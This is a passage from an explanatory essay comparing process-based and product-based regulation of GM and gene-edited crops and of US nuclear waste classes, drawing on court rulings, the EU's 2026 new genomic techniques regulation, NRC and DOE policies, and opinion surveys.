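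Regulation expanded to cover outdoor use as engineered organisms left the laboratory. In 1983 environmental groups sued over the government's approval of a field test of "Ice Minus", a modified bacterium meant to protect strawberry plants from frost. They argued that the National Institutes of Health, a medical research agency, lacked the ecological expertise to approve it, and the courts largely agreed. This was the kind of venue change Baumgartner and Jones describe. Congress held hearings, and in 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which still divides regulation among three federal agencies.

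Its drafters chose product-based regulation, in which the level of scrutiny depends on the characteristics of the finished plant. Under process-based regulation, it depends on the breeder's technique. The drafters held that genetic engineering posed no special risk, so they saw no need for a new law and relied on existing ones for pesticides, food and plant pests.

In practice the American system depended heavily on the technique used to make a plant, as Jennifer Kuzma, who studies biotechnology policy at North Carolina State University, describes in *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops* (2018), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The Department of Agriculture had authority over plant pests. It treated most early GM crops as possible pests because they contained bits of DNA from a plant virus or from *Agrobacterium*, a soil microbe that engineers used to carry genes into plants. That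 DNA had little to do with what a crop might do in a field. When developers began to edit plants without using pest DNA, the department decided, with no public discussion, that those plants needed no review.

This system missed one of the best-documented risks. The lawn-care company Scotts had engineered a golf-course grass to survive the weedkiller Roundup. The grass escaped from field trials in Oregon and clogged irrigation ditches, and removing it cost the company millions of dollars. The department cleared it anyway in 2017, explaining that its authority covered plant pests but not weeds.

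From the beginning, European law defined GMOs by how they were made. Directive 2001/18, which replaced a similar law from 1990, defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that doesn't happen naturally through mating or recombination. Irradiated wheat such as Creso is legally a GMO under that definition, so an annex exempts mutagenesis from the GMO rules.

Europe passed its first GMO law in 1990, six years before shipments of American GM soya set off the big European consumer campaigns, so mass attention cannot have created the legal category. It may still explain why the category lasted, since by the late 1990s any politician who wanted to narrow it would have seemed to be weakening protection.

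### The same weedkiller, three ways

Tagliabue illustrates where this leads with Clearfield, a range of crops from the chemical company BASF that tolerate weedkillers called imidazolinones. These weedkillers block an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. Changing a single DNA letter in the gene for that enzyme can stop the weedkillers from working on the plant. For Clearfield canola, breeders found suitable mutants after treating plant cells with a chemical.

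BASF and the Brazilian research company Embrapa used gene transfer to make a soybean, sold as Cultivance, tolerant to the same weedkillers. They inserted an altered version of the enzyme's gene from thale cress, a small weed that doesn't cross with soybeans. A gene editor could also change the single letter in the crop's own gene.

The main environmental hazard is the same in each case. Farmers who spray one weedkiller year after year favour the weeds that survive it, and a tolerant crop may pass its tolerance to wild relatives. In the southern United States, Clearfield rice passed its tolerance to the weedy rice growing among it by crossing with it. Rotating crops and weedkillers helps against resistant weeds however the crop was bred.

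| How the breeder gets the tolerance | EU law until July 2028 | EU law from July 2028 | EU law from July 2028 if herbicide tolerance had no special treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutagenesis | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules |
| Gene editing, one letter changed | GMO rules | GMO rules, somewhat adapted | Same rules as ordinary crops |
| Gene transfer from thale cress | GMO rules | GMO rules | GMO rules |

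GMO approval in Europe often costs several tens of millions of euros, according to Regnault-Roger and colleagues, so which row a crop falls in makes a large financial difference to a seed company. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture has reviewed herbicide-tolerant crops made by gene transfer but not those made by mutagenesis, while the Environmental Protection Agency regulates the weedkiller used on both.

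Canada comes closer to a real product-based system. Its regulators review plants with sufficiently novel traits, so Clearfield canola went through a safety assessment just as transgenic canola did. This consistency has drawbacks, though. In *Optimising the governance of genetic technologies*, the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises the British government on regulation, reported that some people with experience of the Canadian system found it less clear and more burdensome than the American or Japanese systems. Critics also said that it encouraged breeders to make their plants less novel to avoid a review.

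### A court and a label

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether the directive's exemption for mutagenesis included gene editing. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several environmental groups had brought the original case because they wanted France to stop the growing of herbicide-tolerant rapeseed bred by mutagenesis. They objected to the plants' herbicide tolerance, but the lawyers argued about breeding technique because that was the basis on which the directive regulated crops.

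The judges limited the exemption to older methods with a long safety record. They reasoned that the risks of newer mutagenesis "might prove to be similar" to those of transgenesis. Edited plants therefore came under the full GMO rules, while plants with the same mutation from radiation stayed exempt. The ruling blurred a technical distinction in law by putting a one-letter edit under the same controls as a bacterial gene. Public opinion may have played no part, because the judges had a plausible reading of a text from 2001. Kuzma defends the ruling as consistent with accepted scientific definitions of genetic modification.

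American officials drew the line elsewhere the same year. Congress had passed a national labelling law in 2016, after several states began writing their own. In December 2018 the Department of Agriculture settled the details and replaced "GMO" with "bioengineered". A food needs the label if it contains genetic material modified with laboratory DNA techniques in a way that conventional breeding or nature couldn't have produced, so most foods with small edits don't need it. The department also excluded highly refined ingredients with no detectable modified DNA, such as beet sugar, although a federal appeals court rejected that exclusion in October 2025.

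Kuzma had criticized the draft rule, which would have let companies use a scannable code or a logo with the letters "be". The proposed logos looked like a sun or a smiling face. She thought shoppers who later discovered what the word meant would feel duped.

### Europe's new line

In 2023 the European Commission proposed changing the EU rules. In February 2024 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 307 votes to 263, with the centre right mostly in favour and the Greens and the Left mostly against. The result is Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). According to the Commission, it applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules cover edited plants.

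"New genomic techniques", or NGTs, means gene editing without foreign genes, plus cisgenesis. Transgenic plants stay under the old law. A plant belongs to category 1, known as NGT-1, if nature or conventional breeding could also have produced it. The regulation turns that idea into numbers. Each edit may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, or delete any number of them. A sequence that codes for a protein may contain at most three such edits. If $p$ is the number of chromosome sets in the plant, the total number of modifications $N$ must satisfy

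$$N \le 20p$$

The limit is 40 for maize, which has two sets of chromosomes, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six. Cisgenic plants have separate conditions and may receive much longer stretches of DNA, but only if the DNA comes from plants that breeders could cross with them.

Once officials confirm that a plant is NGT-1, the GMO rules no longer apply to it. Seed packets must identify it and a public database must list it, but food made from it needs no label. Organic farmers are not allowed to use it. Every other NGT plant is NGT-2 and still needs a risk assessment, authorisation and a GMO label. Governments can also ban farmers from growing NGT-2 plants.

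So far this is a fairly good example of legislators restoring an expert distinction that their own law had blurred. But a short annex excludes herbicide tolerance and production of a known insecticidal substance from NGT-1, however small the edit. Parliament claimed credit for the exclusion in its press release, which Europe Sun published as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

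The exclusion doesn't fit the rest of the law. The regulation's preamble justifies stricter treatment of NGT-2 plants by their "more complex sets of modifications", yet a plant with one changed DNA letter goes into NGT-2 if that change makes it tolerate a weedkiller. The preamble's separate reason for excluding herbicide tolerance is that careless use of such crops can produce resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique". That reasoning would also cover Clearfield crops, so it is hard to see why they should stay exempt.

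Herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants both pose real hazards. Insecticidal plants, for example, may harm pollinators as well as pests, and there are good reasons to watch such traits closely. But Parliament restricted the two traits only in edited plants, so the new rule depends on a combination of trait and technique that matches neither hazard. Parliament probably did this for political reasons. These traits made the first GM crops commercially successful and widely disliked, and leaving them under the old rules made the rest of the reform easier to defend. Parliament's supporters could reply that the only law under consideration was one on new techniques, and that it's better to control some of these crops than none. The practical effect may also be small, since Regnault-Roger and colleagues count only 59 studies of herbicide tolerance among more than 1,000 on edited crops. They still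 list the exclusions among the reform's limitations, and the regulation requires the Commission to monitor the effects of these exclusions.

Objectors on the other side think NGT-1 lets too much through. On the day of the final vote, EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried their accusation that Parliament had failed farmers, consumers and breeders. Shoppers who want to avoid edited food will have no label to go by unless they buy organic.

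They also have a scientific objection. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou*, argue that meeting the numerical limits doesn't show that a plant could have arisen naturally. GMWatch is a campaign group, but the French food safety agency, ANSES, also criticised the scientific basis of the draft criteria in 2023. The European Food Safety Authority defended the criteria in 2024.

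Tagliabue is a critic of the campaigners but accepts a premise that helps them, that the slightest change to DNA can have massive effects on a plant. If so, counting altered letters can't establish that a crop is safe. The regulation's defenders can answer that the limits are only meant to establish that a plant resembles the products of conventional breeding, which Europeans already eat without special tests. That answer is consistent, but anyone who finds it unsatisfying has as much reason to worry about Creso.

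The two sides disagree about what to call the plants. GMWatch's *Review 606*, from October 2026, calls them "new GMOs", which links them to three decades of public distrust. In 2018 Kuzma listed "precision breeding" among the names that developers were trying out to avoid that distrust, and in 2023 the British Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act for England. As the strategic explanation predicts, opponents are trying to merge the categories and developers are trying to split them.

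### Is "GMO" a false category?

Tagliabue argues that the word "GMO" leaves out engineered bacteria that make insulin and enzymes for cheese, that breeders can often get the same trait by "GMO" and "non-GMO" methods, and that new techniques keep moving the boundary. Sugar and oil from GM plants are often indistinguishable from ordinary sugar and oil. He writes that there is "no such thing as 'GMO-ness'", so asking whether GMOs are safe makes no more sense than asking whether mushrooms are.

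His best example is the Amflora potato, which BASF engineered to make only one of the two usual kinds of starch, for use in industries such as papermaking. The struggle over its authorisation lasted 17 years, and the company eventually gave up on selling it in Europe. During that struggle, other German developers used mutagenesis to produce a potato with the same starch and put it into mass production with little trouble from regulators.

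Tagliabue wrote the 2017 paper as a reply to Kuzma. It is an imaginary laboratory conversation in which a sociologist speaks lines from Kuzma's 2016 *Nature* article and loses every exchange. Kuzma had written that choosing between product and process was neither logical nor scientific, because how a product is made partly determines its traits. Tagliabue replies that her evidence came from human gene therapy, where the delivery method can itself be dangerous, and that nobody has found anything similar for crops.

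In her Issues in Science and Technology essay, Kuzma makes the stronger argument that people who argue about product and process are often expressing a view about how much regulation they want. For decades, she writes, developers insisted that only the product mattered, and concluded that regulators should leave GM crops alone. With gene editing they began to praise the process as more precise, and reached the same conclusion. In January 2017 the Department of Agriculture proposed to consider whether new biotech crops might become weeds, which is a question about the product. Developers opposed the proposal as unscientific and "process not product", and the Trump administration withdrew it that November.

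That inference is convincing for the developers Kuzma describes, since their argument changed while their interests stayed the same. But it doesn't justify "GMO" as a category of risk. Tagliabue considers risk assessment technical and accepts that risk management is a matter of policy, and most of what Kuzma says about values concerns risk management. He has the stronger argument on whether the technique predicts harm to the person eating the crop.

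In practice, they disagree about what should trigger a review. Tagliabue wants breeders to have every new variety tested, whatever the method. Kuzma considers that impractical, and no major regulator does it thoroughly. Officials who can't examine everything need a quick way to choose what to examine, and a breeder's technique is at least easy to ask about. Gould, Amasino and colleagues (2022), in *Toward product-based regulation of crops*, say that process-based rules are "no longer fit for purpose" and propose chemical and genetic profiling to find the new varieties that differ enough to need testing. If profiling is cheap enough, regulators would have much less excuse for going by technique instead.

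Academic critics of the industry don't defend grouping these techniques together either. Millstone et al. (2015) object to arguments for or against "a single family of innovations" and say that each technique has its own benefits and risks. The category has little intellectual support, but it has lasted because laws, labels and businesses depend on it. Companies that sell "non-GM" foods, for example, have little reason to want a finer distinction. According to Kuzma, American sales of foods with that label rose from $12.9 billion in 2012 to $21.2 billion in 2016.

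### What the public makes of it

People who object to GM food seem to object to the whole category rather than to particular traits. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64% of their American sample opposed it, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how small the risks or how great the benefits. Someone who really holds that view has no reason to distinguish a weedkiller-tolerant soybean from a more nutritious one. These absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted than other people.

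Absolute opposition on that measure comes to about 45% of the whole sample, which is probably too high, since people can tick "no matter what" on a survey without having to act on it. Kuzma, summarising a decade of polls, estimates that about 20% of American consumers would refuse GM food whatever the benefits and about 60% would weigh them up. Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues also disputed the finding in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), arguing that most of this opposition comes from worry about consequences.

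In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) reported that people with more extreme opposition scored worse on questions about science and genetics but rated their own understanding of GM food more highly. The pattern appeared in the United States, France and Germany. It didn't appear for climate change, so it doesn't hold for every issue on which people disagree with scientists. If experts try to restore their distinctions by explaining them, the people who disagree with them most may also be the least likely to think they need an explanation.

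Many people probably didn't distinguish one breeding technique from another even before the issue drew public attention. In a 2015 survey by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, about 80% of Americans supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which would include nearly all food.

People can tell kinds of plant breeding apart when someone explains the difference. Beghin and Gustafson (2021) reviewed studies of what consumers would pay for food from newer techniques, including gene editing and cisgenesis, and found that people consistently discounted it less than transgenic food. Another review, of 74 consumer studies, found a general preference for gene-edited over GM food. Acceptance also rose when the change had some social benefit rather than only cutting producers' costs, so traits matter to people once they hear about them. Most of these answers are hypothetical, though, and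 come from people who had just read a description of the technique, which European shoppers won't get when they buy NGT-1 tomatoes.

Views on GM food did not follow party lines when pollsters last checked directly. In the Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights*, a 2016 survey of 1,480 American adults, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats considered GM food worse for health, and 16% of each party cared a great deal about the subject. Views differed far more by personal concern. Of the people who cared a great deal, 75% considered GM food worse, against 17% of those who cared little or not at all. Drummond and Fischhoff likewise found no clear political gap over eating GM food. By 2018 about half of all adults considered GM food worse for health, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans are narrowly divided over health effects of genetically modified foods*, so views could become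 more negative even though the earlier surveys had shown no clear party divide.

A party division is now more plausible. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of pesticides and GM crops, brought his Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement into Donald Trump's coalition in 2024 and became health secretary in 2025. In May 2026 the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 41% of adults supported MAHA and that most of them were Republicans. *One in 4 Americans Supports MAHA* (Rozansky, 2026) reports a much lower figure from an October survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. A difference that large suggests that many people support MAHA only loosely, so their answers depend on how pollsters ask the question.

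Many people outside the MAHA movement share its worries. KFF found that 75% of the public wanted more regulation of chemical additives in food and 64% wanted more regulation of farm pesticides. In April 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,639 adults about banning glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup that farmers spray on most herbicide-tolerant GM crops. About 70% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats supported a ban, as did 72% of MAHA supporters and 70% of everyone else.

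Those numbers are about glyphosate, a weedkiller, so they can't rule out a party gap on GM food. Most respondents had also heard little about glyphosate in recent months, and according to Zaller, people divide only after they have heard their leaders disagree. If a gap opens, Republicans could be the more worried party, because the best-known critic of GM crops now belongs to their coalition. Cultural cognition theory would predict the opposite, since people who dislike restrictions on business should be the least likely to want a ban.

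## What happened when regulators tried to rank nuclear waste by danger?

American law classifies nuclear waste largely by the process that produced it, much as European law classifies crops. Regulators have made two big attempts to classify it by danger instead. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear activities, tried to exempt the least radioactive waste from special controls, but Congress stopped it two years later. In 2018 the Department of Energy, which has to clean up after decades of making nuclear weapons, proposed to stop classifying some of its waste in one of the most dangerous categories. That policy has survived changes of party in the White House, but the department has applied it to very little waste.

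### Four classes of waste

Spent fuel is used fuel rods from a reactor. Reprocessing plants can dissolve the rods to extract plutonium, and what remains is high-level waste. Transuranic waste is material contaminated with elements heavier than uranium. It includes the gloves and tools of people who made plutonium bomb parts. Low-level waste is nearly everything else, including hospital waste and worn-out reactor parts.

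The Congressional Research Service's *Radioactive Waste Streams* (2006) compares the radioactivity of the waste classes in curies. One curie means that 37 billion atoms break down every second.

| Class | Source | Curies per cubic metre | Where it is meant to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | Reactors | 105,000 to 2.7 million | A deep repository, which the US doesn't have |
| High-level | Reprocessing | 6,700 to 250,000 (after conversion to glass) | The same |
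| Transuranic | Mostly weapons work | 47 to 147 | A deep salt repository in New Mexico |
| Low-level | Reactors, hospitals, industry | 6.7 to 20 on average | Shallow burial |

The classes overlap in radioactivity, although their averages suggest a clear ranking. Some low-level waste may contain up to 7,000 curies per cubic metre, more than the weakest high-level waste in the table. Curies are also only a rough guide to danger, which also depends on which elements are present, how long they last and whether they can get into groundwater.

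The law defines high-level waste mainly as "highly radioactive material resulting from the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel". This definition depends on both the waste's origin and its radioactivity, but Congress never said how radioactive the material must be. The Energy Department therefore manages most of its reprocessing waste as high-level until it formally decides otherwise.

*Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two federal sites that manage similar waste differently. A site in Idaho manages its dried caesium and strontium waste as high-level. The Hanford site in Washington State doesn't manage its 1,936 capsules of caesium and strontium as high-level, although they also came from reprocessing waste. In 2001 the Department of Energy's own reviewers complained that some high-level waste was less hazardous than low-level waste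 that could acceptably be buried near the surface.

Waste labeled high-level is more expensive to dispose of. It generally has to be melted into glass and stored for a repository that nobody has built, whereas low-level waste can be mixed into grout, which is similar to concrete, and buried. In 2017 GAO put the cost of grouting at $153 a gallon at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, and the cost of turning similar waste into glass at Hanford at about $1,081 a gallon. The Department of Energy has around 90 million gallons of waste in tanks.

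### The waste "below regulatory concern"

Regulators also had to decide when waste is so weakly radioactive that it can be treated as ordinary waste. They had already made some small exemptions, including a 1981 NRC rule that let hospitals and laboratories dispose of certain weak wastes without regard to their radioactivity. Soon afterwards, the NRC consulted on a more general exemption. More than a quarter of commenters endorsed the idea, according to the NRC's *History and Framework of Commercial Low-Level Radioactive Waste Management* (2007). These supporters mainly wanted the commission to act quickly.

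Congress took up the idea in the Low-Level Radioactive Waste Policy Amendments Act of 1985. Only three states had working disposal sites, and they were tired of taking other states' waste. The act told the NRC to set standards for exempting waste with radioactivity low enough to be "below regulatory concern". Exempted waste could go to an ordinary landfill. In August 1986 the commission published a policy statement on what a company should submit to get an exemption.

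A second policy statement, published in the Federal Register (1990) on 3 July, went much further. It covered consumer products, recycled metal, and the land and buildings of closed nuclear plants as well as waste. It also set numerical limits in rems, a unit of radiation's biological effect on a person. The people most exposed to an exempted practice could receive an average of up to 10 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year, or 1 millirem if the practice was widespread, as with consumer goods. The combined dose to everyone affected had to stay below 1,000 person-rem a year, which is what 100,000 people would receive at 10 millirem each.

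The commission didn't claim that these doses were harmless. It assumed that every dose adds some risk, in proportion to its size, and it used a coefficient of $5\times10^{-4}$ fatal cancers per rem. For someone who receives 10 millirem, or 0.01 rem, in a year:

$$0.01 \times (5\times10^{-4}) = 5\times10^{-6}$$

Each year of exposure at 10 millirem carries a one in 200,000 chance of fatal cancer. Over 70 years, the risk adds up to $3.5\times10^{-4}$, or about one in 2,900. At 1 millirem a year, both risks are one-tenth as large.

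According to the notice, people in Denver receive 60 to 70 millirem a year more from natural sources than people in Washington, D.C., and this doesn't seem to affect where anyone chooses to live. A return flight across the country adds about 5 millirem. The average American received about 360 millirem a year from all sources, so another 10 millirem would increase that by less than 3%.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), however, considers a one in 10,000 chance of developing cancer excessive, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the NRC's 10-millirem limit, the lifetime risk of fatal cancer alone was three and a half times that.

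The limit on the combined dose caused an argument inside the commission. By the NRC's own coefficient, 1,000 person-rem would cause half a death a year, which the notice described as less than one. But the limit applied to each exempted practice separately. In a dissent that the NRC (1990) sent to Congress, Commissioner James Curtiss calculated that about 15 practices near the limit would cause between 5 and 10 cases of harm a year. He strongly supported having a threshold but wanted it set at 100 person-rem, in line with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That lower limit would have brought the total below one.

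### Why Congress revoked it

Opposition came quickly. *Below Regulatory Concern*, a 1991 law review note by Koren Geer, lists five states that had banned such waste from landfills: Maine, Minnesota, Vermont, Iowa and Pennsylvania. The campaign group Public Citizen, 28 other groups and the state of Maine sued the commission. An EPA official had called an earlier version of the exposure limits "totally inappropriate". Senator George Mitchell of Maine told the Senate that up to 30% of the radioactive waste from commercial nuclear plants could end up in landfills.

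Some of the criticism did blur the classes of waste. Representative George Miller of California warned that unscrupulous operators could use the policy to put "highly radioactive waste" in landfills. But he was worried that companies would cheat and nobody would catch them, a concern that someone could have while fully understanding the difference between weakly and highly radioactive waste.

Many critics also objected that nobody had asked them. A family can choose whether to live in Denver, but it can't easily avoid slightly radioactive metal in a frying pan. Slovic's early surveys had found that people judged risks partly by whether exposure was voluntary, but the NRC's comparisons ignored this. The commission also declined to consider whether a practice benefited society, calling that a value judgement for others to make, but even a tiny risk is hard to accept when the regulator won't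 discuss the benefit.

The commission then made matters worse by insisting on its power to overrule states that set stricter rules. Its chairman, Kenneth Carr, told Congress that local rules would create a confusing patchwork without making anyone much safer. Curtiss argued that if the risk was too small to concern the NRC, the NRC had no good reason to dictate how a state handled the waste. His logic seems right to me. The commission's position was certainly bad politics, since it gave governors who accepted the risk calculations a reason to object.

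In February 1991 the NRC began a consensus-building process and deferred requests for waste exemptions. In July it put a complete moratorium on the 1990 policy. The talks collapsed in December because some of the affected groups wouldn't take part, and the commission extended the moratorium indefinitely. Congress revoked both policy statements in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew them in the summer of 1993 (NRC, 1993).

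Congress did not change the NRC's older power to grant exemptions, so the agency went back to deciding them case by case. People still buy smoke detectors that contain a little radioactive material. The distinction between trivial and serious radioactivity therefore survived in individual decisions, but the attempt to make it a general rule failed. As Baumgartner and Jones would expect, the distinction did well while a specialist agency handled it but badly once Congress, the states and the courts were involved.

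There is little sign that the parties divided over it. Mitchell and Miller were Democrats, and Democrats held majorities in both houses, but a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the 1992 act. His signature is weak evidence of Republican support, because this was one small part of an enormous energy bill.

### A narrower definition of high-level waste

The Energy Department's later policy concerned material that was far more radioactive. Work on it began in 2016 under Ernest Moniz, President Obama's energy secretary. The department published a proposal in October 2018, under President Trump, and a final version in June 2019. It argued that the word "highly" in the existing definition of high-level waste must mean something, so some reprocessing waste must fall outside the definition, and it didn't ask Congress to change the wording.

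Under the Department of Energy's 2019 decision, reprocessing waste is not high-level if it meets either of two tests:

1. Its radioactivity is within the limits for Class C, the strongest low-level waste that normally qualifies for shallow burial, and the disposal site meets its safety standards.
2. It doesn't need a deep repository, and a technical assessment shows that the chosen site would meet its safety standards.

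Critics called this circular, because the department was defining high-level waste as waste that needs a deep repository, when the definition was supposed to establish which waste needs one. The department reasonably replied that Congress had created the category to identify such waste. The second test is also awkward because it depends on the burial site as well as the waste, so a barrel that passes at a dry site could fail at a wet one. This may be sensible engineering, but it makes the class harder for an outsider to check than a simple numerical limit would.

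The department received 5,555 comments, of which about 360 were distinct and the rest were copies of form letters. Most expressed concerns or questions about health, safety and the environment. NRC staff agreed with classifying waste by its radiological characteristics and suggested the safety condition that the department added to the first test. The directors of six national laboratories also supported the policy, although those laboratories belong to the Energy Department.

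Washington State objected strongly. Its officials said the change would let the federal government abandon millions of gallons of waste at Hanford, the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *U.S. DOE To Change Classification of Hanford's High-Level Nuclear Waste* reported. Oregon, downstream of Hanford on the Columbia River, had similar fears, and its Democratic senator Ron Wyden opposed the proposal. Many local leaders near the sites disagreed. Those in the Tri-Cities, the towns closest to Hanford, wanted the state to consider the plan, and the Energy Communities Alliance, which represents local governments around the department's sites, had called for a new approach to waste in 2017.

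President Biden's administration reviewed the policy in 2021 after receiving letters for and against it. In December the Department of Energy (2021) affirmed it, stating that a waste's risk depends on its characteristics rather than its origin. By then the department had used the policy to send eight gallons of wastewater from Savannah River to Texas.

In 2026 the policy still applies to only two kinds of waste, both from Savannah River: up to 10,000 gallons of wastewater and some contaminated equipment. In a 2024 settlement, the department said it would not use the policy to dispose of Hanford's treated waste or close tanks within Washington State. Congress went further and barred the department from spending 2026 funds to apply the policy at Hanford. A 2024 Supreme Court ruling also made the policy more vulnerable to legal challenge, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's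 reading of an ambiguous law.

Meanwhile the department has reclassified much more waste by other routes. In 2004 Congress gave it a separate power to do so in South Carolina and Idaho, and it has used this for about 34 million gallons at Savannah River. On 31 July 2026 it used a procedure from 1999 to decide that treated waste from three groups of tanks at Hanford is low-level. Nuclear Engineering International reports that contractors will remove the most radioactive elements, turn the rest into grout, and send it to Utah or Texas.

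### Party, place or trust?

Party explains little of what the federal government did. Democratic appointees started the policy, Republican appointees completed it, and later Democratic appointees kept it. A Republican Congress banned its use at Hanford in 2026, in a defence bill that President Trump signed.

Within Washington State, it is harder to tell whether party shaped opinion. The Democratic state government objected, while the Tri-Cities, which vote Republican, were more favourable. But the Tri-Cities also depend on Hanford for jobs and would benefit from a faster cleanup, so either party or local interest could explain their view. Nobody seems to have surveyed residents in a way that would separate the two.

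The waste's destination explains the settlement better than its danger does. Washington State had fought the reclassification of Hanford's waste, but it accepted a plan to treat some of it as low-level provided that portion left the state, even though moving the grout would not change its chemistry.

Trust also matters, and it is understandably low at Hanford. Of the site's 149 older tanks, 67 have leaked or are suspected of leaking, with a combined loss of more than a million gallons. Under the policy, the department that pays for the cleanup also decides which waste qualifies for the cheaper treatment. In 2021 Tom Clements of Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group, told the Weapons Complex Monitor that the department might eventually bury even its glass canisters as low-level waste. The policy includes no such plan, but Clements was worried about how officials would later use their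 discretion.

The 2004 law dealt with some of this distrust. It requires the department to consult the NRC and get state approval for a disposal plan or permit, whereas consulting the NRC is optional under the 2019 policy. Efforts to classify waste by its contents have progressed furthest where someone other than the department has to check the classification, but these safeguards may not be the only reason. The law covers only two states, which may have been more willing from the start.

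Nevada is a clearer test of whether politicians' positions followed their party or their location. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site to study for a deep repository. In 2002 President George W. Bush approved the site. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, a fellow Republican, vetoed it, but Congress overrode the veto. Nevada's Republican and Democratic senators both opposed the repository, and the Democrat, Harry Reid, later helped end its funding.

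Slovic, James Flynn and Mark Layman studied opinion about the project in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (1991). Interviewers in several surveys asked 3,334 people what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository, and recorded 10,000 associations. More than half were either negative consequences, such as death and pollution, or negative ideas, such as "dangerous". Only about 1% were plainly positive. Slovic and his colleagues attributed the negative responses to a collapse of confidence in the scientists, officials and companies that manage nuclear technology.

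These surveys are good evidence of a very negative policy image, in Baumgartner and Jones's sense, but not of blurring. The interviewers asked about a repository for the most radioactive waste, and "dangerous" is a fair description of spent fuel. To detect blurring, they would have had to ask the same people about hospital waste and compare the answers. The surveys also can't show that distrust caused the dread, since people who already dread something may distrust whoever is in charge of it.

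### Finland's local veto

A community can accept the most dangerous class of waste, as one in Finland did. Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government can't approve a nuclear facility unless the host municipality agrees. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's nuclear utilities, investigated several places for a spent fuel repository and chose Eurajoki, on the west coast. The municipal council voted for the repository by 20 to 7 in 2000, and parliament ratified the decision by 159 to 3 the following year.

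Finland also kept the classes of waste separate. Since 1992 the power company at Eurajoki has put its low- and intermediate-level waste in rock caverns 60 to 100 metres down. The repository for spent fuel is more than 400 metres down, and the public argument about it didn't stop the shallower one from operating.

The veto probably helped Posiva win Eurajoki's consent, because people who can refuse have less reason to fear being tricked. But Eurajoki already had two reactors, many residents worked in the industry, and the municipality expected more tax revenue. Posiva chose a place that was likely to agree. Nevada had no commercial reactors and a history of nuclear weapons tests, so a Finnish-style veto there might only have produced an earlier refusal.

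### What to call the water at Fukushima

Since the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, its operator has pumped water through the damaged reactors to cool them. A filtration system removes most radioactive elements from the water but can't remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water. In August 2023 the operator began releasing the filtered water into the Pacific. It first dilutes the water to below 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre; the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 10,000. Before the release began, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible.

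Japan's government calls the water released from Fukushima "treated water", while China's calls it "nuclear-contaminated water". Japan's agriculture minister, Tetsuro Nomura, had to apologise after saying "contaminated water" to reporters. China classified the water by its origin, arguing that water that had touched melted fuel was unlike the tritium-bearing water that ordinary nuclear plants, including its own, release. Japan based its answer on what the water contained, as the Energy Department had.

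Japan had the better case on the water it released, but the word "treated" had once been misleading, so people who had heard the earlier assurances had some reason to doubt the later ones. In 2018 the operator admitted that most of the filtered water in its tanks still exceeded the limits for elements other than tritium. In 2021 the government narrowed the term to water that met those limits, and the operator promised to filter the rest again.

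China banned all Japanese seafood, extending suspicion of the water to fish caught far from Fukushima. In South Korea the dispute did follow party lines, at least among politicians. The conservative government accepted the safety findings, while the main opposition party held rallies against the release. The two sides also disagreed about how friendly to be towards Japan, which gave them a reason unrelated to tritium to take opposing positions.

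### The 2025 order on radiation limits

A similar division could now develop in the United States. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon the assumption that every dose of radiation adds risk in proportion to its size. In May 2025 President Trump issued an order that called the assumption flawed and told the commission to reconsider it, with fixed limits as a possible replacement. The commission also had to reconsider the rule that companies keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. The order gave it until November 2026 to finish revising its regulations. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, moved to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule from his own department's requirements.

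The order questions the assumption behind the 1990 arithmetic that even small doses carry some risk. If small doses do no harm, multiplying 0.01 rem (10 millirem) by a risk coefficient is meaningless, and the line between trivial and serious radiation depends on biology rather than a judgement about acceptable risk. It is very hard to find out whether small doses do harm, because the predicted effect of 10 millirem is far too small to detect among ordinary cancers. But regulators can exempt weak waste without settling the question, as the NRC tried to do in 1990 while accepting that the waste would carry some risk.

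The order also ties a president to one side of a technical question that few voters had heard of. On Zaller's account, that matters only if Democratic leaders take the other side and the public notices. This hasn't happened so far with the waste classes, partly because disputes over them have mostly been between the federal government and particular states. GAO's *Nuclear Waste*, from October 2026, is still largely about such disputes. Experts told GAO's auditors that some states may be exceeding their legal authority over radioactive waste. The cleanup could last until 2100 and cost up to $840 billion.

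## How did separate questions about vaccines become a party difference?

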